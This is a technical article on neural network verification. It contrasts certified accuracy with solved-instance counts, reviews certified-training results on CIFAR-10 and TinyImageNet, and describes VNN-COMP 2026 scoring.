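# Certified accuracy and solved-instance counts in neural network verification

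## What a verifier returns and two ways to count it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs at once. Much of the field concerns image classifiers. Even an accurate classifier can switch its label when an image's pixels change too slightly for anyone to notice. Testing can find such a change but can't rule one out, because there are far too many slightly altered images to try. A verifier is a program that tries, and sometimes manages, to prove that no such change exists.

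Researchers report how often a verifier succeeds in two ways. In machine learning, where the aim is usually a better network, papers report certified accuracy, the share of a test set for which the verifier completed the proof. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, papers count how many problems on a fixed list a verifier settled before a time limit. Both numbers come from the same kind of run, so they are easy to confuse.

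### Local robustness and the three outcomes

A classifier f gives an image one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. Take an image a whose correct label is y. The network is locally robust at a, with radius ε, if

> f_y(x) > f_j(x) for every label j ≠ y and every x with ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition on x means that no pixel value of x differs from the matching value of a by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a radius of 2/255 lets all pixels change at once, each by up to two steps in either direction. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, state the property in nearly this form, except that they allow ties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give a more general version, which requires only that the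 outputs move by no more than some small δ and doesn't mention labels. Their version can hold even at an image the network misclassifies. The version above always fails there, because a itself lies within the radius and is therefore a counterexample.

A verifier works on one instance at a time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. A run on it can end in three ways:

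- **Verified:** the verifier proves the property.
- **Falsified:** the verifier finds a counterexample, here a specific altered image that gets the wrong label. Anyone can check it by running the network.
- **Undecided:** the verifier produces neither a proof nor a counterexample, because time ran out or something failed.

Many papers write "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified because the verifier receives a description of a counterexample and searches for an input that satisfies it.

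A verifier can leave an instance undecided without running out of time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave each verifier 900 seconds per instance. More than half of the undecided results came close to that limit, but almost a third came in the first few seconds. The paper attributes these early results to many verifiers rejecting a large number of the instances.

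### How a verifier reaches its answer

The fast method is bound propagation. The verifier starts from the range that each input may take and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each value inside the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes −(x₁ + x₂). Each result passes through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, and the output is minus the sum of the two. The task is to prove that the output always exceeds −5. Both hidden sums lie between −4 and 4, so after the ReLUs both lie between 0 and 4, and the output lies between −8 and 0. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property,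 because −8 is below −5. The property is nevertheless true, because the two sums are opposites, so only one can be positive at a time and the output never drops below −4. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

A verifier for a classifier bounds the score differences f_y − f_j. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) calls the network certifiably robust if all the lower bounds are at least zero. A negative bound could mean either that the property fails or that the bound is too loose to prove it. This makes the method incomplete, meaning it may stop without an answer even when the property holds. A survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), ran complete and incomplete algorithms on the same problems and found that many of the incomplete ones finished far sooner, but many also returned "violated" for properties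 that hold. A "violated" result without a counterexample is better read as undecided.

Branch and bound makes the method complete by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one separately. In the small network, when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second unit is always 0 and the output is at least −4. On the remaining inputs, the first unit is always 0 and the output is again at least −4, so two pieces finish the proof. Splitting the input square into quadrants also works, but takes four pieces. The verifier discards any piece whose bound proves the property, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits again. For ReLU networks this process must end, because once the splits have fixed whether each ReLU is on or off, the network is a linear function on that piece and linear programming can settle the question exactly. Most strong tools combine several methods. α,β-CROWN, which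 came first at VNN-COMP 2026, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact analysis last.

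A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and it may need an enormous amount. With k ReLUs that could be either on or off, there are up to 2^k combinations to consider. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof, and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs there are.

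Worst-case times are little help in predicting a typical run, though, and typical runs vary widely. Bounds often show that a ReLU stays on, or stays off, throughout the radius, and such a ReLU needs no cut. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports mean verification times on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, at a radius of 0.1. Two networks of identical architecture had 4,804 ReLUs each. In one, the bounds left about 121 ReLUs unsettled on average, and verification took 3.52 seconds. In the other, they left about 546 unsettled, and verification took 135.74 seconds, nearly forty times as long. Total size did not predict the time well, since a network with 48,064 ReLUs averaged 46 seconds and one with 500 averaged 312. Those two had about the same number of unsettled ReLUs, so that number doesn't fully explain the times either. The paper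 points to a second factor, the number of wrong labels that the bounds eliminate at the outset, which was almost seven out of nine for the large network and none for the small one.

Verification times also vary within a single network. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin by which a property holds or fails and found that instances with wide margins were easy and those with narrow margins were much harder. The trend was similar for all the solvers they tried, which suggests that some instances are inherently hard, not just hard for a particular tool. They also point out in their 2019 article that the radius affects difficulty for the same network. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), most runs on robustly trained networks stopped almost at once, while a few took orders of magnitude longer.

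### Certified accuracy, solve rate and the cactus plot

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and that the verifier proves robust at ε. Under the definition of local robustness above, this is the number of verified images divided by the size of the test set. Some papers list correctness as a separate condition. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this and calls the measure "verified robust accuracy". The separate condition makes sense there because the certifier only shows that the predicted label won't change, whether or not that label is correct.

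*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, explains that a network's certified accuracy falls as the radius ε grows, so ε must be fixed to get a single figure of merit. Undecided images count as failures, so this figure is a lower bound on the share of test images at which the network is robust.

The solved count is the number of instances that a verifier verifies or falsifies within the timeout, and the solve rate is that count divided by the total number of instances. Published tables can label the solved count misleadingly. The VNN-COMP 2026 report lists 3,164 instances for α,β-CROWN under the heading "Num Instances Verified", but α,β-CROWN falsified 1,182 of these by finding counterexamples.

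A cactus plot shows runtimes as well as the number of instances solved. A tool's solved instances are sorted from fastest to slowest, and the plot has a point at (k, t) if the k-th fastest took t seconds. This means the tool can solve k instances when it has t seconds for each (SAT Competition, *SAT 2007 Competition Phase 2*, 2007). A better tool's curve runs lower and reaches further right. Most curves stay low for a long stretch and then rise steeply, which shows the spread of runtimes described above. Some researchers swap the axes, so that better curves lie higher and further left. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) does this and calls the result a cumulative distribution function.

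If two tools' curves cross, their ranking depends on the timeout. Even if the curves don't cross, the timeout affects how far apart the tools appear. SAT-Race's *Result Analysis* (2006) compares solvers for logical formulas. The three best were clearly ahead at a limit of 900 seconds, but the differences shrank when the organisers let the top six run for up to 30,000 seconds.

### Ten test images

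The following log is invented. It records one network on ten test images at a radius of 2/255, with a timeout of 100 seconds.

| Image | Network's label | Outcome | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | correct | verified | 0.3 |
| 2 | correct | falsified | 2 |
| 3 | correct | verified | 0.4 |
| 4 | wrong | falsified | 0.1 |
| 5 | correct | undecided (timeout) | 100 |
| 6 | correct | verified | 7 |
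| 7 | correct | verified | 0.6 |
| 8 | correct | falsified | 31 |
| 9 | correct | undecided (out of memory) | 5 |
| 10 | correct | verified | 58 |

The network labels nine images correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. The verifier proves five robust (1, 3, 6, 7 and 10), so certified accuracy at 2/255 is 50%. It also falsifies three (2, 4 and 8), which brings the solved count to eight and the solve rate to 80%. The points of the cactus plot are (1, 0.1), (2, 0.3), (3, 0.4), (4, 0.6), (5, 2), (6, 7), (7, 31) and (8, 58). Images 5 and 9 add no points.

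Suppose a better search finds a counterexample for image 5 after 40 seconds. The solve rate rises to 90% and the cactus plot gains a point. Certified accuracy stays at 50%, because an image with a counterexample is no more certified than an unsolved one. If the verifier had proved image 5 robust instead, certified accuracy would have risen to 60%, but the solve rate would still be 90%, so the solve rate alone can't distinguish the two improvements.

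If a network is so fragile that a verifier finds a counterexample for every test image in under a second, the verifier's solve rate is 100% and its cactus plot looks excellent, but the network's certified accuracy is zero.

The timeout affects both measures. With a limit of 10 seconds, the same log gives a solve rate of 60% and a certified accuracy of 40%, though the network is no less robust. The choice of images can affect the solve rate alone. Image 4 needs no verifier, so a benchmark builder might reasonably leave it out. The solve rate would then be seven out of nine, or 78%, but certified accuracy would still be five out of ten, because its denominator is the whole test set.

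A cactus plot can be drawn for verified instances only. For this log, the curve would end at 5, and dividing that by ten gives the certified accuracy. The SAT Competition's 2007 plots separated the two kinds of answer. Certified accuracy can't be read from a plot that pools them.

### What each table holds fixed

A table of certified accuracies usually compares networks, with one training method per row and the same data, radius and verifier throughout. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses α,β-CROWN as its verifier, while *CTBENCH* (2024), a library for comparing training methods, uses MN-BaB. A table of solved instances compares verifiers, one per row, on a fixed set of networks and properties. The instances needn't share a radius, and many don't involve image perturbations, so there may be no ε to report with the total.

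If a verifier solves more instances of an unchanged benchmark on unchanged hardware, the improvement comes from the verifier or its tuning. If certified accuracy rises from one paper to the next, the new network may be more robust or only easier to verify, or the paper may have used a stronger verifier or a longer timeout. A comparison within one table rules out the last two explanations if every network was checked with the same verifier and timeout.

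The division isn't strict. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* uses certified accuracy to argue for a certifier. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, it reports a certified accuracy 0.3 percentage points below the 95.7% it cites as the state of the art. But the 95.7% is for a convolutional network, and the new certifier handles only simpler, fully connected ones. Because the network and the certifier both differ, the small gap can't be attributed to either.

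### Where the two habits come from

Counting solved instances comes from competitions between SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Biere and colleagues date the first competition to 1992 and the regular annual series to 2002. All solvers run on the same formulas and the same hardware. Limmat won the 2002 competition by one instance in a tie-breaking round. SAT-Race's *Results* (2006) lists how many of 100 formulas each solver settled, counting both satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. The practice continues in the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, a related family, which ranks entrants by the number of instances with a final answer and breaks ties by total time, according to the results pages hosted by CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens.

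A SAT solver naturally gets equal credit for either answer, because its job is to settle a formula that someone else supplies. Neural network verification adopted many of the tools of SAT solving. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver (SMT extends SAT to arithmetic and other theories), and Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the language in which VNN-COMP states its properties, began as a subset of the standard language for SMT. SMT solvers also have their own competition, and Reid records in *Cactus plot / Survival plot* that cactus plots are a usual way to summarise its results. Given these links, it is unsurprising that neural network verification also adopted the practice of giving both answers equal credit.

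Bunel and colleagues observed in 2017 that people mostly evaluated trained models on held-out data. Certified accuracy is also a percentage of test images, but it counts an image only if the label is proved right throughout the radius and not only at the image itself. At ε = 0 it reduces to clean accuracy. Because the images are a sample, a certified accuracy of 50% is an estimate of how often the proof would succeed on new images of the same kind. A solve rate supports such an estimate only if the instances were drawn at random, which is true of some benchmarks but not others. Of those that Ladner and colleagues describe, safeNLP, which tests text classifiers, uses a random selection of 1,080 properties. Challenging Certified Training takes a set number of instances from each of four bands of difficulty, from those that α,β-CROWN settled within 10 seconds to those that it failed to settle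 in 1,000, so a solve rate on it depends partly on the mix its designer chose.

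## Certified training on CIFAR-10: accuracy at a fixed radius

Certified training optimises a provable bound on a network's worst-case loss, which makes the network easier to verify. Papers on it compare methods by certified accuracy and have gradually settled on similar tests. Most use CNN7, a network with seven convolutional and fully connected layers, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) call the de facto standard in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Researchers train it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, once for a radius of 2/255 and again for 8/255. Many also train it on TinyImageNet, which has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes, for a radius of 1/255. A verifier then checks 10,000 held-out images, often with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

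*CTBENCH* collects the published figures for the main methods. Four of them are below, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP (2021 version) | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
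| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |

This protocol has several advantages for people who design training methods. It covers a whole test set, so nobody can improve the figure by picking easier images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reported every CIFAR-10 result on all 10,000 test images, and counted an image as attackable whenever the solvers gave no answer in time. The figure also describes a single trained network that someone could deploy, and is reported with that network's clean accuracy. Because everyone uses the same radii, a new paper can quote older results beside its own without retraining anything. Papers often do this because retraining and verifying take a lot of computation, but *CTBENCH* objects that the quoted figures come from different verifiers and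 time budgets.

The argument for deploying networks from certified training is weaker at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10. The published MTL-IBP network for 8/255 reaches 53.35%, so it mislabels almost half of the unaltered images, and few people would want to deploy it. At 2/255, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points.

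A low certified accuracy also doesn't show that a network is fragile. *CTBENCH* reports 88.67% clean accuracy for a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training) at radius 2/255. Strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images, but the verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each, so the table lists certified accuracy as roughly zero. The network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere up to 72.41%. The corresponding upper bound for the MTL-IBP network in the same table is 67.69%, so the adversarially trained network may well be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

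### How the figures rose

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the interval arithmetic of the previous section, applied during training. For each training image it yields a range for every score. Gowal and colleagues built a worst case out of these ranges by taking the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. They then trained on a mixture:

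> loss = κ · L(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

L is the usual classification loss. Training began with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowered κ and raised the radius. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but this training moves the network towards weights that make them much tighter. At a radius of 8/255, the method raised certified accuracy from 21.78% to 32.04%. Verification used Gurobi, a commercial solver, with ten minutes per image to solve the problem exactly, and fell back on a coarser linear relaxation when time ran out.

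*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which keeps interval bounds for the hidden layers but uses tighter linear bounds for the output. CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255, compared with the 44.12% the paper reports for IBP. At 8/255 the paper reports 33.06%, though later papers quote 33.38%. Verification used bound propagation alone, without branching, so there was no timeout. The paper's CIFAR-10 networks also had a different architecture from CNN7.

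*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR. Bounding the whole radius with intervals restricts the network heavily, so SABR runs an attack to find a damaging point within the radius, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that point. The resulting loss is no longer a valid bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because the verifier checks the trained network from scratch. The paper used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

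MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), takes a simpler route to the same compromise. Its loss is a weighted average:

> (1 − α) · L(attacked image) + α · L(interval bound)

Its published figures come from OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier. The weight α depends strongly on the radius. In the best settings that *CTBENCH* found for CIFAR-10, α was 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. So at the smaller radius the network trains almost entirely on attacks, and the interval bound gets just enough weight to keep the network's robustness provable.

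At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about 19 points from the 2019 IBP figure to the 2023 MTL-IBP figure. At 8/255, it rose by about 3.5 points from 2018 to 2023. The verifier changed several times over these years, as did the architecture and the amount of tuning.

### What the verifier contributes

Gowal and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network's verified error depends heavily on the verification method, so they used an exact solver despite the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues later trained a small network with IBP at 8/255 and verified it with two kinds of bound. Interval bounds gave a verified error of 73.34%, while CROWN, a linear method whose bounds are normally much tighter, gave 82.68%. CROWN lost its usual advantage because the training had fitted the network to interval bounds.

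They also report that the 2018 record at 8/255 needed an extra adversarial loss during training. Without it, the verified error was 72.91% with the solver-based check and 73.52% with interval bounds. In that case, the extra loss lowered the verified error by about five points, and the better verifier lowered it by about 0.6 points.

The proportions are quite different for newer methods. *CTBENCH* verified the same networks with three verifiers at a radius of 2/255. The columns give the certified accuracy in percent under each one.

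| Trained with | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The order of the four networks under IBP bounds is exactly the reverse of their order under MN-BaB. Someone who had invented MTL-IBP in 2018 and checked it with interval bounds would have recorded a certified accuracy below 1% and probably abandoned the method. SABR and MTL-IBP succeed because they rely less on the bounds during training and leave more of the proof to the verifier, which works only if the verifier is good. The rise at 2/255 therefore can't be divided into a share for training and a share for verification, because the training methods that produced it depend on the verifiers.

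The choice between strong verifiers matters much less. *CTBENCH* ran MN-BaB and OVAL on 10,000 images at 2/255, and their results differed on 15. At 8/255, their results differed on nine.

### Re-tuning the older methods

*CTBENCH* put all the methods into one codebase, tuned the settings of each, and gave them the same verifier and time limit. It also fixed some faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using statistics from the current batch of training images. In some implementations, those statistics changed more than once within a single training step.

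At 2/255, certified accuracy rose for all four methods, by between 0.8 and 3.1 points. At 8/255, IBP gained 0.3 points and SABR 0.2, MTL-IBP stayed level, and CROWN-IBP lost 0.8. The published figure for IBP at 2/255 was 52.85%, from an incomplete verifier. The re-tuned network scored 54.22% with interval bounds and 55.99% with MN-BaB, so roughly 1.4 points of the gain came from the new training run and 1.8 from the verifier.

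Separating the effect of the corrected code from that of tuning is harder. *CTBENCH* argues that this can't be done in general, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code didn't, but it gives one example from IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised that to 93.80%, so tuning accounted for 0.62 of the 0.70 percentage points gained.

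Newer methods have smaller leads over better baselines. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, which is still large. At 8/255, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.13.

*CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary, which weakens the comparison. At 2/255, the re-tuned CROWN-IBP network gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP each lost more than a point of clean accuracy. These results don't show whether CROWN-IBP improved overall or only traded clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

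### Comparing whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues addressed that problem by comparing sets of networks instead of single results. For each method, they looked for the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. A network is on the front if every other network that beats it on one accuracy does worse on the other. A method with a better front is better whether clean or certified accuracy matters more.

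They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. For each method and radius, they ran three searches of 100 trials with different random seeds, then merged the results. They varied nearly every setting, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training. They excluded regions of little interest by requiring, for instance, at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255.

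Complete verification of 300 networks per method would have taken far too much computation, so they used only fast incomplete verifiers during the search, then ran α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per image, on a selection of the networks on the front. This shortcut is reasonable, but it is least reliable for networks whose certified accuracy depends most on the verifier. Among the networks on each front, the rank correlation between the fast and final rankings by certified accuracy averaged 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. For MTL-IBP at 2/255 it was only 0.33. Fast verifiers badly underestimate the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP networks, so the search may well have discarded some that would have ranked highly under α,β-CROWN.

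Even so, the fronts beat most published results. The next table compares the grid-search results from *CTBENCH* with the network with the highest certified accuracy on each front from Kaulen and colleagues. It again lists clean accuracy first.

| Method | 2/255, grid search | 2/255, front | 8/255, grid search | 8/255, front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
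| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, changed the most. At 2/255 it gained 3.8 points of certified accuracy and 8.7 points of clean accuracy over the grid search. Kaulen and colleagues trace much of this to κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. Later papers had stopped changing κ gradually during training, but Kaulen and colleagues found that the gradual change helps a good deal. In the original publications, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP by 9.3 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. The lead is 3.7 points when both methods are tuned the same way and verified with the same tool, so more than half of the published lead came from something other than the newer training loss.

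Even after 300 trials, plain IBP's best certified accuracy was still 55.99%, more than eight points behind SABR and MTL-IBP, so some of the progress at 2/255 is real. SABR and MTL-IBP now perform similarly, though SABR tends to keep more clean accuracy and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy.

Tuning mattered even more on TinyImageNet. The published SABR network had 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy. The new search found a SABR network with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, both higher than the published MTL-IBP network's. With equal tuning, MTL-IBP leads SABR by less than two percentage points in certified accuracy and has lower clean accuracy, whereas the original papers suggested that MTL-IBP was far ahead on this dataset.

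At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. Their best certified accuracies are within one point of each other, and IBP and CROWN-IBP are the better choices when clean accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and the results at this radius support that. The record certified accuracy was 32.04% in 2018, and the improved version of IBP reached 34.97% in 2021. The best network in the 2026 study reached 35.74%, a gain of less than one point after five years of newer losses and heavy tuning.

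A better verifier wouldn't help much here either. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of 35.41%, and attacks succeeded on all but 36.02% of the images. Even a perfect verifier could raise that network's certified accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the obstacle is the training. At 2/255 the corresponding gap is 3.3 points. The stall has been observed in IBP-based training, mostly on one architecture, and other families of methods might not stall.

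### Tuning on the test set

All of these searches used the test images to select settings, and the reported results come from the same images. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this is problematic, but they followed the field's practice to keep their results comparable.

Suppose ten sets of training settings are equally good, and random variation gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the ten measurements will on average be about 0.8 points too high. A search over hundreds of trials has many chances to select a lucky result like this. Kaulen and colleagues found this effect when they retrained the networks from their fronts with three seeds each. The averages no longer formed a front, because some settings had reached it through a lucky run.

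To test the effect of tuning on the test set, they set aside a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, tuned on those, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, every front tuned this way was strictly worse than its counterpart tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 almost every front was. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises.

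That conclusion is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the experiment may exaggerate its size. It set aside a fifth of the training images, and a network trained on less data would do somewhat worse regardless of how it was tuned. The absolute figures in the tables above are probably slightly optimistic. Comparisons between methods are less affected as long as each method had the same number of trials, which was true in the 2026 study but rarely in the original publications.

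### How much the time limit matters

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying the final networks took far longer than finding them. For MTL-IBP, the search took 237 hours, including all the training. Complete verification of the ten or so networks from the front took about 1,311 hours, or more than five days per network on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor.

Kaulen and colleagues then considered a limit of 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000. The total time would have fallen from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR, with almost the same networks on the fronts. These figures amount to a six- or sevenfold saving, although the paper describes it as more than tenfold. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to stay at 250 seconds to preserve the fronts, which saved only about half the time.

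A saving of this size is expected, given the spread of runtimes described in the previous section. At the longer limit of 1,000 seconds, the average was about 47 seconds per image, so fewer than one image in twenty can have used the full time, yet those few images accounted for most of the total runtime.

The shorter limit lowers the certified accuracies, since some proofs need more than 100 seconds. It lowers them by similar amounts for all the networks, so it is nearly always enough for choosing between two training methods. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding good settings, but accept that a paper needs long ones to report the highest certified accuracy. They would prefer the field to aim for networks that can be verified quickly, and they name the SABR and MTL-IBP papers as examples of gaining extra certified images through longer timeouts.

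### Sampling error and random seeds

If a network's certified accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error from sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 64% and n = 10,000, it is 0.48 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. With 200 images, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval is about ±6.7. The published CROWN-IBP and SABR networks differ by almost nine points at 2/255, but a comparison that used a different 200 images for each network couldn't reliably tell them apart.

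Comparisons on the same images are more precise than this suggests, because networks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *CTBENCH* found that, at 2/255, networks from six training methods all certified 4,311 of the 10,000 images and all failed to certify 2,350. If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 507 and 35. The precision of a comparison therefore depends on how many images only one of the two networks certifies. If one network certifies 300 images that the other misses, and misses 260 that the other certifies, the difference is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.24 points, a third of what two independent samples would give.

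That is the sampling error for two finished networks. A claim about training methods must also allow for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. According to *CTBENCH*, the published results are usually the best of three seeds, whereas the results for its own networks are averages over three. For the four methods in the tables above, the standard deviation of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

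At 2/255, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% and SABR 63.62%. With three runs each, that difference is about one and a half standard errors, too small to show which is better. The gap of more than eight points to IBP is too large to be explained by variation between runs. At 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99%, SABR 34.97% and MTL-IBP 35.23%, differences too small to rank the methods with three seeds. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds. This rule is lenient because if two single runs each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.7, so gaps slightly above the threshold will often arise by chance.

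Le and Cao (2026) report much larger variation in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, for up to five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.007, the mean certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of the Martian surface, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

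Le and Cao compare these deviations with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. They infer that such gains are unconvincing, which goes too far for certified training. Their ten networks had ordinary training, with nothing in the loss to make them provable, so whether a proof succeeded at a given radius probably depended largely on the random seed. Certified accuracy also drops steeply around the radius of 0.007, with the mean falling from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Networks trained for provability vary far less, and *CTBENCH* reports deviations of under one point for them. Le and Cao are still right to ask for confidence intervals, particularly at 8/255.

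Their study also bears on the habit of reporting the best seed. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the seeds produced networks that really did differ, and the best one would have stayed easier to certify on new images. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so much of the best seed's advantage would have disappeared on the next 50 images.

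## VNN-COMP 2026: points for solved instances

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has ranked verifiers every year since 2020. In the first edition, participants ran their own tools and reported the results. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the arrangement still in use, in which the organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines and all networks and properties come in standard file formats.

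Thirteen tools entered in 2026. Participants vote on the proposed benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The rest form a separately ranked extended track, which had six benchmarks and 245 instances. α,β-CROWN won both tracks. The figures below are for the regular track.

### One set of rules for every tool

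A benchmark's proposer sets a timeout for each instance, and the timeouts may add up to at most six hours. The proposer can divide this time into a few long runs or many short ones. The 21 instances of the cGAN benchmark average about 17 minutes each, while the 1,080 instances of safeNLP get 20 seconds each. Two benchmarks went over the cap in 2026, LinearizeNN with 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5. The cap limits how much computation the competition needs, but it also means that a benchmark can't contain a whole test set. With 10,000 images, six hours would leave 2.16 seconds per image, whereas papers on certified training often allow 1,000 seconds.

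Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer virtual processors but have a graphics processor. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the newer of the two graphics machines. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust its timeouts accordingly. The adjustment matters for short timeouts because start-up took 0.9 seconds for nnenum (Stony Brook University) and 10.9 seconds for ACT (University of New South Wales).

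Ladner and colleagues say the goal is to compare verifiers objectively on scalability and speed. Common instances, equal-cost machines and a range of subjects serve that goal well. Besides image classifiers, the 2026 benchmarks include networks that predict power flows, detect malware and estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, so a tool built around one kind of network can't win by doing well on that kind alone.

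The points for each instance are simple:

- A correct proof earns 10 points.
- A correct counterexample earns 10 points.
- An incorrect result costs 150 points.
- A timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown" earns nothing.

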